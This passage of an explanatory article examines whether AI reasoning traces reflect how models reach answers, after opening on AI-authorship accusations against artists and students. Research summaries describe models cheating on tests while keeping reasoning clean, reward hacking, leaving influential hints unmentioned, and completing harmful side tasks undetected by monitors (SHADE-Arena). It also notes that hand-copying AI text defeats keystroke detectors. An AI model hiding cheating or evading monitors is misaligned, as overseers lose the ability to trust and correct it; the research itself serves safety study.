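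The accuser won most of the bets. One interviewee estimated that only ten or twenty artists had ever cleared themselves, and none of the completed bets in the interviewees' own cases cleared the artist. Another interviewee thought that people rarely challenge an artist whose work has no visible problems, which would explain why accusers usually win. Voters may also tend to side with accusers. To test these explanations, researchers would need cases in which they already knew who had used AI, just as researchers in the Twente proctoring experiment knew who the planted cheaters were.

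In one bet, 157 of 202 voters (78%) decided that the artist had used AI, as did 252 of 287 (88%) in another. The voters were not independent, which makes these majorities less impressive. They watched the same stream and could read the same chat, where organisers sometimes removed hints or muted people who disagreed. Interviewees described their judgement as trained intuition rather than a method of detection.

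Some people also treat refusing to take part as a confession, although one accuser pointed out that "there are plenty of socially anxious artists". One artist agreed to a bet thinking she would win if she finished a drawing live. She learned only after losing that the vote decided the outcome. Another artist reported online abuse to the police, who opened a case.

Most of the interviewees still saw some value in the practice, mainly as a deterrent. One called it "a filter" and rejected the idea that a stream could settle a case for good. The study included few accused artists, and people who lost or withdrew might judge the practice more harshly.

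### Did the student write the essay?

A student accused of using AI for an essay can offer the document's version history, the series of earlier drafts that many word processors save automatically. Somebody probably typed the essay if its 2,000 words appeared gradually over three evenings, and probably pasted it in if they appeared in a single step.

But the student could have typed the words from an AI's answer on another screen. Like the artist paid to repaint an AI picture, she would leave a record of real work without having composed anything. An honest student who writes her drafts on paper and types up the last one would leave a similar history. So a steady history is good evidence against pasting but much weaker evidence of authorship, and a sudden block of text isn't proof of cheating.

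A keystroke log is more detailed because it records each key press and its timing. *IRIS* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring a document's history, uses such logs to infer what a writer was doing. It labels a long pause before a burst of text as planning, fast typing with few pauses as putting ideas into words, and a passage with more than three deletions as reviewing. These rules are reasonable for helping writers look back at their own work, but they could mistake copying for composing, because someone copying an essay also pauses to read the next sentence and deletes typing errors.

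*On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) tested whether timing can separate people who compose a text from people who copy one. The two groups' timing differed by about 1.28 standard deviations, but overlapped so much that even the best possible test would be wrong at least 26% of the time. If the test made errors equally often in both groups, a verdict of "composed" would be at most about 2.8 times as likely for a real author as for a copyist (0.74 / 0.26), which is too little evidence to clear or convict a student.

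The study also tested five classifiers, programs that sort typing records into human-written and AI-generated text. They caught every case in which software had inserted text without a human typing rhythm. But when the record had such a rhythm, at least 99.8% of attempts to fool them succeeded, whether software had forged the timing or a person had typed the text. A student can therefore defeat these checks by copying AI-generated text by hand, without any software to imitate typing.

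The study concludes that keystroke timing "confirms only that a human was present", which is roughly what a proctor's webcam establishes. It recommends evidence tied to the content, such as how the text changed as the writer refined it. A student copying a finished essay would find it harder to produce a history in which she drops her first argument, moves a paragraph and rewrites the introduction to match. She could still do it by asking an AI for several drafts and copying those in turn. A short conversation about why she dropped the argument would help to show whether the revisions were her own.

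### Should creators have to document their work?

After the Square Enix row, the journalist Tom May argued in *The Square Enix AI fiasco convinces me we all need to start…* (2026) that sketches and drafts might be the only proof that a person made something. Clients have a fair interest in such proof because many are paying for human work. Shen and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of respondents would not pay the same price for AI-generated art. An artist who had herself been accused of using AI sympathised with commissioners who can't draw and find out from strangers online that their picture may be AI-generated.

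Some records also take little effort to produce. Parka Blogs suggests showing a file's layers, which is quick, or talking about the work, which doubles as marketing. Moran's studio already sent clients the initial sketch and later stages of each picture. A sketch sent to a client weeks before any complaint is better evidence than a video made in response to an accusation, because the artist sends it without knowing what the complaint will be.

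But the same blogger thought it silly to record a time-lapse just to tell people a drawing is hand-drawn, and said it takes away the joy of making art. Shen and colleagues found artists keeping archives of sketches, project files and recordings in case they had to defend themselves. Because a sudden change of style can look suspicious, artists may also feel pressure to keep drawing in the same way. They could then start choosing methods that leave a convincing record over ones that would make a better picture, which would be a case of Power's "colonisation" in illustration.

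Even a complete record can't settle a disagreement about the rules. The Chinese artists and commissioners disagreed about whether tracing, AI-generated references or automated brushes counted as using AI. Agreeing before a commission starts on which tools the artist may use and which files she will keep would be fairer than demanding proof afterwards.

People accuse the musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan of using AI art whenever he uploads a video, and once did so because of a font. In October 2026 he responded in *Not Everything is AI Art* by publishing the stages of a comic-book sequence he had made with a hired illustrator. He also admitted that a couple of licensed images in his videos were apparently AI-generated and that he hadn't noticed, so even an honest creator can't always vouch for everything in a finished work. Jordan thought shouting "slop" at artists harmed them more than the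 most exploitative AI model did. He gave only the illustrator's first name, Steve, because he feared the accusations would damage Steve's reputation.

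## Does an AI model's visible reasoning show how it reached its answer?

An AI model that produces visible reasoning writes out its working every time, before anyone has doubted the answer, whereas a student accused of using AI has to search for drafts that might help. The text often reads like a person thinking aloud, going through the options, having second thoughts and correcting mistakes.

Researchers can also study a model in ways they could never study a student. They can stop it partway through its reasoning and make it answer, change what it has written so far, ask it the same question a hundred times, and inspect the numbers inside it as it works. They have used these methods to test whether visible reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the model's answer.

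### Why the steps help the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer question gives the model more to process side by side in each pass, but not more steps in a row. A long calculation in which every step depends on the last may therefore not fit into one pass. The model can get round this by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back on the next pass, as a pupil might write down 180 and 720 because she can't keep both in her head.

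He and colleagues proved that on some problems of this kind, no model, whatever its training, can do better than guess if filler replaces its reasoning. But the proof doesn't require the reasoning to be truthful or even readable, so a private shorthand would work as well as plain English.

Developers don't necessarily reward truthful reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers rewarded correct answers in the right format, regardless of the content of the reasoning. The training therefore favored reasoning that helped the model reach the right answer, whether or not it described how the model got there.

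Visible reasoning is therefore a mixture of trace and account. Thereza Imanishi-Kari's binder also mixed the two, but a reader could tell the printed tape from the handwriting. In a model's reasoning, a sentence that holds a number the model needs later can look the same as one that only sounds like thinking.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted hints in questions to see whether the models' reasoning would mention them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in tests like this, hints often strongly affect a model's answer, but its reasoning rarely mentions them. A reader would see a sensible argument for option B without learning that the model chose B because of the hint.

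Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the missing steps. If the answer gets worse, the result is harder to interpret because, as He and colleagues note, the cause may be how the model processes damaged text. *Broken Chains* (2026) found that models can do worse with cut-off reasoning than with none, perhaps because they try to complete the unfinished argument and get it wrong.

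Chen and colleagues (2025) gave hints to newer models trained to reason at length, and these models also left hints that had influenced their answers out of their visible reasoning.

Perhaps the models' answers were fixed before they wrote any reasoning, and the reasoning only justified those answers. To test that, researchers need to know when a model's answer becomes fixed.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

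Boppana and colleagues looked for this moment in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used four-option multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. Others came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to solve. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways.

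One was a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on random-length stretches of reasoning to predict which option the model would eventually choose.

Another was a forced answer. They cut the reasoning off, made the model answer immediately and recorded how probable it considered each option.

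Finally, they gave the text so far to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the first model seemed likely to choose. They told the second model not to solve the question itself, and to answer "N/A" if the text did not yet favour an option.

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning performative if the probe and the forced answer reveal the final choice long before the reader can identify it. They are not accusing the model of deception.

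On the MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answer were often right from the start of the reasoning, while the reader took much longer to get there. R1's best probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over every point in the response, compared with 25% for guessing. On the GPQA questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

To compare the two sets of questions, Boppana and colleagues divided each response into twentieths and plotted the accuracy of each method along the way. They smoothed the curves and measured how steeply each one rose. Their performativity measure is the average difference in steepness between the probe's curve (or the forced answer's) and the reader's:

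| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time throughout a response, while the reader's accuracy climbs steadily from 30% to 90%. The probe's accuracy rises by 0 and the reader's by 0.6, so the measure is 0.6. If both climb from 30% to 90% together, the measure is 0.

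The figure of 0.417 therefore doesn't mean that 42% of R1's reasoning was for show. The measure compares slopes, so it would also miss a gap that stayed the same size. On the hard questions, R1's reasoning looks almost entirely genuine, but GPT-OSS's still looks about half as performative as it did on the easy ones.

### Could the probe be misleading?

A probe might compute part of the answer itself instead of detecting one the model has already reached. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels and found that it did no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because random labels contain nothing a probe could learn and apply to new questions. The forced answers are a better check, since they don't use a probe, and they show the same difference between easy and hard questions.

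The probes were also trained only on MMLU questions and were less accurate on GPQA (68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS). A poor probe would detect the model's answer late, which would make the reasoning look more genuine than it was. Again, the forced answers suggest that this doesn't explain the result.

The reader may have been slow partly because its instructions favoured "N/A" over an early guess. This would widen the gap on both sets of questions, so the difference between the two gaps is more reliable than the size of either.

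Two of the responses show the contrast. In the first, R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In the second, R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. It first leaned towards the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

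Whether a question is easy depends on the model. In smaller versions of R1, the probe generally could not identify the final answer to an MMLU question as early. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A large model can probably recall many answers that a small one has to work out.

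### How much of the reasoning is surplus?

If a model settles on an answer early, stopping it then should not reduce accuracy much. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, this saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA, it saved 33% of the tokens without reducing accuracy.

Other researchers have found similar amounts of surplus text. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) tested five model configurations and found that 52–88% of the reasoning came after the answer could be recovered from the earlier text. In a test in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing the last segment of the reasoning cut the token count by 27% and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%.

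These figures describe the end of the reasoning better than the beginning. A model might need the first third of its steps to reach an answer and write the other two-thirds afterward, so a reader who dismissed the whole text as a performance would be wrong about the steps that led to the answer.

### When a model writes "wait"

Visible reasoning often includes passages where the model seems to change its mind. It might write "wait" or "actually", go back over an earlier step, or write that it has just realised something. This could easily be a habit of style, like the artist in a generated time-lapse flipping the canvas to check the composition.

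Boppana and colleagues asked Gemini to mark these moments in R1's answers to the MMLU questions. The responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout (215 of 522) had 2.0 changes of course per 100 steps, while the rest had 4.5. The corresponding rates for GPT-OSS were 5.3 and 9.6.

The paper's opening summary says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, a stronger claim than these numbers support. Steps containing "wait" are a little over twice as common when the model is less certain (4.5 / 2.0 = 2.25). A "wait" is therefore useful evidence of real uncertainty, but models also write it when their internal answer hardly changes.

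The word is even less reliable as a sign of when a model changes its mind. In R1's MMLU responses, reconsiderations were twice as common within ten steps of a jump in the probe's confidence as elsewhere. The pattern didn't hold on GPQA, and it changed substantially when the researchers altered the number of steps or the size of the jump.

### Do most mismatches come after the answer has settled?

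Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied timing in nine open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of problems in mathematics, logic, planning, general knowledge and science. They used the "logit lens", which applies a model's final output stage to the activations of earlier layers to see which tokens the model already favours.

At each step, they checked whether the model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. A step counted as a match if both were true or neither was. On average, 61.9% of steps matched. The match rate varied between sets of problems, from 4% for one model on a planning task called ProsQA to 92% for another model on a general knowledge test.

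Li and colleagues then sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping types. "Confabulated steps", in which the model keeps writing while the internal signal barely changes, made up 58.0%. They concluded that mismatches typically occur after the model has settled on its answer.

Their method tracks the correct answer, but the model may give a different one. Suppose the correct answer is 900, and a model settles immediately on 890, writes ten steps of working and answers 890. The probability of 900 stays low and 900 never appears in the text, so every step counts as a match. The reasoning would get a perfect score even though it was entirely performative.

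The definition of a confabulated step is also looser than the name suggests. It requires a mismatch and a change in probability of less than 0.02, but the probability itself can be low. A step could qualify because the text had already stated the answer while the internal signal stayed flat at 0.05. This may have happened often, since about 85% of confabulated steps came from responses in which the internal signal had not reached the correct answer at least two steps ahead of the text. On MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge test, the written answer tended to come before the internal signal, which is the reverse of the order expected from an early, hidden decision.

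Li and colleagues looked more closely at 1,704 confabulated steps and found that the correct answer had an average probability of 0.85. These steps do therefore fit their description, but they make up less than 2% of the total.

Their interventions are better evidence. Replacing the text of confabulated steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the reasoning off at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random one, perhaps partly because confabulated steps come later, when the model has written more of what it needs.

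So the models could do without many of these steps, but 58.0% is not a reliable estimate of how many came after the answer had settled. The figure also covers only mismatches, not all reasoning.

Li and colleagues also found that reasoning helped models most on the problems where the timing matched worst. If this held generally, the reasoning that models relied on most would also be the least informative to readers. But the pattern disappears without ProsQA, where the models almost never succeeded without reasoning and got over 94% right with it. The internal signal settled early even on these problems, so it may partly reflect how prominent a word is rather than whether the model has worked out that it is the answer.

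### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Information can be present inside a model without affecting what it does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld argue that identifying an internal state doesn't explain its role, and that changing the state is a stronger test. They describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced an internal feature representing Texas with one representing California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

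Li and colleagues tried something similar by removing the part of a model's activations that pointed towards the correct answer. In one test with 20 problems, 55% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but in several other tests none did. They tried four strengths of intervention and reported whichever changed the answer's probability most. At high strengths, one model produced only repeated fragments of a word. A wrong answer from a model in that state shows that the intervention damaged the model, but it isn't good evidence that the researchers removed a decision.

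### Right answers from wrong steps

Whether an argument's steps are correct is a separate question from whether they reflect what the model did. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that a model can reach a correct answer through memory, luck or errors that cancel out, so anyone who checks only the answer will miss the faulty reasoning.

Checking every step is difficult in ordinary prose, so Puduppully and colleagues used artificial school mathematics problems, for which a program can work out exactly which quantities a solution needs. In one problem, the task is to count the organs in a salt marsh, given facts about manatees, their salivary glands and other parts. There are 21 manatees and each has 21 salivary glands, so a solution that used the first number in place of the second would still get the right total, but the checking program would reject it.

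Researchers trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on correct solutions of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with invalid steps. That share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23.

The last figure includes 352 solutions that the program couldn't parse, some of which a human reader might find merely garbled. Another 384 had sound format and arithmetic but did not fit the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantities. These 384 make up 16% of the correct answers, and a reader would have to compare each step with the question to catch them. Some of the answers may also have been lucky, because always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

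The researchers also trained models on solutions copied from unrelated problems. These models got 82% of the answers right on problems of familiar length, although every solution they wrote was for a different problem. Models trained to give only the answer did slightly better, at 88%, so the copied steps did not help.

When the researchers scrambled roughly the first 30% of each training solution, the models learned to write a block of jumbled words followed by normal steps. None of their solutions passed the check, but they still answered 75% of problems with 15 operations correctly, compared with 25% for models that wrote no steps. A text can therefore greatly improve a model's answers without being a valid argument.

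Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness. A wrong step might accurately record a wrong calculation, which would be useful to a reader who wanted to know what had happened. Their models were also tiny compared with DeepSeek-R1, and large models may behave differently. The experiment does show that reasoning can become less reliable on harder problems even when every training example was valid and nothing rewarded the model for hiding anything.

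*Reasoning Theater* shows that harder questions make a model depend more on its written steps, but harder questions can also make those steps more likely to be wrong.

### A performance or a check?

A pupil who sees at once that 36 × 25 is 900 and then does the long multiplication may be checking her answer or putting on a show for her teacher. The page looks the same either way. But if the long multiplication came to 890, a pupil who was checking would look for the mistake, while one who was putting on a show would write 900 anyway.

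A model's later reasoning steps can be useful as checks even if it has an answer early on. In 314 responses, Li and colleagues found that the model's internal answer never changed during a confabulated step, and they thought this ruled out such checking in those steps. But they had defined confabulated steps as ones that barely changed the answer's probability, which excluded almost any step that revised the answer. And a good check won't change an answer that is already right.

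In R1's response to the Python question, later reasoning clearly corrected a confident early answer. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found a more systematic example in how models interpret words such as "some". People often take "some of the students passed" to mean that not all of them did, although logically all of them might have. After 128 tokens of reasoning, the model EXAONE-Deep accepted the "not all" reading in 61.5% of cases, but by the end it accepted it in only 17.9%. Anyone who stopped the model early and saw it accept this reading would usually have been wrong to treat that as its final answer.

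Early predictions can also mean different things. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model would be right if it stopped now from the chance that it will be right if it carries on. Two responses can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, even if one has a 75% chance of being right if stopped now and the other only 25%. Further reasoning would lower the first response's chance of being right and raise the second's.

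A probe trained to predict the final answer has a similar limitation. It might detect that a model is likely to choose B before the model has done the reasoning that leads to B, just as a friend might predict someone's vote before they have decided. Forcing an answer shows what the model would choose at that point, so the evidence is more persuasive when both methods agree, as they largely did for R1.

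In the early-stopping tests, cutting two-thirds of R1's tokens on the easier questions lowered its accuracy by about 3%, and some of that loss may have come from the probe's mistakes. The extra checking could be worthwhile for a medical question but not for a pub quiz. In either case, the length of the reasoning isn't a reliable measure of how unsettled the answer still was.

Later reasoning seems to have less effect when models decide whether to comply with a request that may be harmful. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) took partial reasoning from four models and had each model finish its response eight times from the same point. After a fifth of the reasoning, the eight responses mostly agreed on whether to comply. Deciding early can be reasonable, since some requests are obviously fine or obviously not. But a good check should make a model better at both refusing harmful requests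 and accepting harmless ones, and reasoning didn't consistently do that for any of the four. It mostly made them either more or less willing to comply in general.

### When the steps do the work

Erasing a model's reasoning tests more directly whether the model needs it. He and colleagues did this with open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. When they erased only part of the reasoning, accuracy depended on how often the remaining part already stated the answer. On problems like these, the models were clearly not writing up something they had worked out beforehand.

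However, shuffling the sentences did no harm, while shuffling the tokens did as much harm as erasing everything. The answer is usually somewhere in the finished reasoning, and the model can find it even if the sentences are out of order. These tests show that a model needed its reasoning as a whole, but not that it needed every step or that the steps accurately describe how it reached its answer.

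In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, in 30 runs, and confirmed that in every run the model used its written steps to produce its answers. Before training, the best of the three answered only 41% of the questions correctly on its first attempt, and the others 6% or less. The questions were hard for such small models, so the result agrees with Boppana and colleagues' findings on size and difficulty.

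A model is most likely to rely on its visible reasoning when a problem needs more consecutive steps than it can manage internally. When it can recall the answer or find it almost immediately, it is more likely to have settled on the answer before writing the reasoning. A reader can't always tell which happened from the text, but can ask the same model to answer repeatedly without any reasoning. If it is right nearly every time, the written steps are poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

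Some researchers have hoped that reasoning would be reliable whenever a model needed it, since the model would have to do its thinking in the open. Bürger and colleagues tested this with difficult medical diagnoses. They counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. Then they compared how often the model was right with and without a particular fact about the patient, such as their sex:

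minimum share of correct answers influenced = (accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the fact

For example, if a model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% of the time without it, the patient's sex must have influenced at least 20% of its correct answers (0.10 / 0.50). In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical detail at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

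The model couldn't have given these diagnoses without reasoning, so it wasn't deciding first and justifying itself later. The explanation may be that a model needs written steps for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory results into familiar units, but can take the patient's sex into account in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues expect a factor to appear more reliably in the reasoning if the model needs many consecutive steps to deal with it, but they have not yet tested this.

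The method can't show which individual diagnoses depended on the patient's sex. No explanation can list every small influence, but most doctors would want to know about a factor behind a fifth of the correct answers. The models hardly ever mentioned it, so its absence from their reasoning is almost no evidence that it didn't affect the diagnosis.

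## What happens when visible reasoning is trained on, summarised or shown to please a reader?

A model may leave a patient's sex out of its reasoning without writing for an audience. But developers give the reasoning an audience when they let it affect the model's score in training.

Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another AI model) gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader sees only the answer, how well the reasoning reads doesn't affect the reward. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that such reasoning can contain things developers would penalise in an answer, such as an intention to cheat, and that a monitor, usually another AI model, can scan for them.

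Suppose the developers start penalising those statements. In a hypothetical coding task, the model earns 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses 1 point if its reasoning mentions cheating. Its programs pass 20% of the time when it doesn't cheat and always pass when it does.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.2 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 0 |
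| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 |

The developers wanted the penalty to make the model honest, but cheating silently earns five times as many points as writing an honest program. If honest programs always passed, both would earn 1 point, and the penalty would be more likely to work. It is therefore most likely to backfire on hard tasks, where honest programs fail more often.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, found that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning was better at catching cheating than one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers penalised the model during training for stating bad intentions, its reasoning came to look clean while some of the cheating continued.

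Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced an extreme case to try to repair it. They trained a small model to pass the programming tests it could see without being flagged by a monitor, then used other tests to find out which programs worked. In the version they studied, 86.3% of the programs cheated. The monitor flagged 1.4% of those and 2.9% of the others, so a cheating program was slightly more likely than an honest one to come with clean reasoning. They picked this version because it hid its cheating, so it shows how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

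### Pressure that nobody intended

Korbak and colleagues list several ways training can shape a model's reasoning even when no penalty targets it. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also make its reasoning look good. Human raters who can see the reasoning may let it influence their scores. Developers who read the reasoning only to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may still end up favouring models whose cheating doesn't show in their reasoning.

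Models may also be trained to shorten their reasoning, because every token takes computing power. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a large model for shorter reasoning and had another model rate how understandable and complete it was. On graduate-level science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning can become misleading even when the grader sees only the output. They trained three open models on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one task, the model was told to stay under a word limit but rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it compared two responses that people had rated equally and was rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini to the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, it was asked to write a correct program but rewarded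 only if the program passed some tests and failed others. Yan and Hewitt also trained control models on the same tasks with correct rewards.

By the end of training, the models with faulty rewards did the wrong thing 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the controls, but their reasoning still mostly discussed the task as stated. A model could reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times as much. The monitor flagged only 18% of the wrong outputs and passed the other 82%. Even if it had never flagged a control model, a pass would have been only about 1.2 times as likely for a control model as for one doing the wrong thing (1 / 0.82).

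In some coding runs the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to check. The monitor did better when the reasoning contained a draft of the program, because it could look for the fault there. A stronger monitor helped a little on the word-limit and coding tasks, but not on the comparison task, where the preference for Gemini rarely appeared in the reasoning.

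This reasoning was close to a staged record, although nobody had rewarded the models for how it read. A model probably doesn't need to deliberate to write too much or favour Gemini, so training could change the output without changing the reasoning. The faults in these experiments were also crude. A developer would soon notice answers three times too long, but a subtler fault might go undetected for months if the reasoning sounded right.

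### The reasoning that Anthropic's graders saw

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries not to train on their reasoning. But in an April 2026 risk assessment, it reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a training task). These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

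An earlier, separate error had exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Redwood adds that graders had seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that errors had also exposed reasoning in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes.

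Redwood argued that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the first error. It guessed that somebody could have noticed the later, larger one in a few hours, for example by reading 100 random samples of what the graders received. If 8% of everything the graders received included reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 samples did would be about 1 in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier error. Redwood also suggested an automatic test that would change only the reasoning in an attempt and see whether the reward changed.

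These were an outsider's guesses about how Anthropic works. Redwood also praised the company for disclosing the problem, and noted that Anthropic's argument that the model was safe did not rely much on readable reasoning. Anthropic had written that monitoring reasoning is not a reliable way to detect attempted harm in general.

### Did the exposure change the models?

The exposure would matter only if the reasoning affected the reward. Code that only checked whether the model had filled in a spreadsheet correctly would have given the same score whatever the reasoning contained. But in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score responses by what people are likely to prefer. Such a model could well give a lower score to reasoning that mentions cutting corners. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

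Anthropic's tests gave mixed results. Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so in mathematics it was not using a private code. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never managed this when reasoning at length, but Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Mythos 5's success rate was back near zero, although a prompt tuned for the purpose raised it to 9.2%. Mythos 5 was also better than the recent Claude Opus 4.8 at following instructions to keep certain things out of its reasoning, which Anthropic counts as weak evidence that its reasoning has become harder to monitor.

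None of this isolates the effect of the error. More capable models might be better at controlling their reasoning anyway, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were trained with the same error but almost never succeeded on SHADE-Arena when a monitor could read their reasoning. To measure the effect, Anthropic would have to train the same model with and without the error.

Redwood thinks Claude models probably put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but doubts that these accidents are the main reason. It suspects that training on answers also affects the reasoning, partly because Claude sometimes reasons in the answer itself. Models can also inherit habits from older ones, because Anthropic starts training a new model partly on their transcripts, and some earlier models in that line had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

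OpenAI found a similar error in its own training and published an investigation in May 2026. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI built a system to detect when graders had seen a model's reasoning and ran it on past training. The grader involved had scored 1.5% of the attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that a standard measure of the model's monitorability stayed fairly constant. It also retrained another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

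Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had raised. Its remaining concern was rare statements. If the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, that would be 15 attempts in every million (1.5% × 0.1%), too few to show up in an average score. But training might still remove the statements safety researchers would most want to read. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed any such statements at perhaps 3%.

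### How much can monitors learn from today's models?

Researchers at the large AI companies think visible reasoning is still useful on balance. Models need written steps for long problems, so a model planning something complicated would struggle to keep the whole plan out of its reasoning. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe this argument as central to their safety work at Google DeepMind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise reports in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning, but warns that it is "not a silver bullet".

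Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had an AI model rate other models' reasoning for legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored well on difficult questions. A tidy reconstruction of the reasoning would also score well, since it is easy to follow and leads to the answer. Emmons and colleagues recommend using their ratings alongside tests in which a model deliberately tries to evade a monitor.

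Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tested monitorability more directly in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) and found current models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. In some tests, they changed something that should affect a model's behaviour and checked whether a monitor could detect the effect from the model's reasoning. In others, they gave models mathematics and physics questions with only a few known routes to the answer and checked whether the reasoning mentioned one.

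Mythos 5 did about as well as earlier Claude models on Anthropic's mathematics and physics tests. Anthropic left out the other kind of test because the changes had barely affected its recent models' behaviour. The good result is therefore evidence that Mythos 5 writes down how it solves equations, but little evidence of whether it would write down a plan to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version and found it better than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8 at completing harmful side tasks undetected. It could often do so without any written reasoning, although its actions then tended to be less subtle.

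A model could also learn to shape its reasoning on request. Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI concluded that models' current ability to do this is unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring. They treat this ability as an early warning sign, and OpenAI has reported it for new models since GPT-5.4 Thinking. They also repeated OpenAI's commitment not to put direct training pressure on its leading models' reasoning. The grading accident shows that keeping this commitment takes careful checking.

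### Training for readable reasoning

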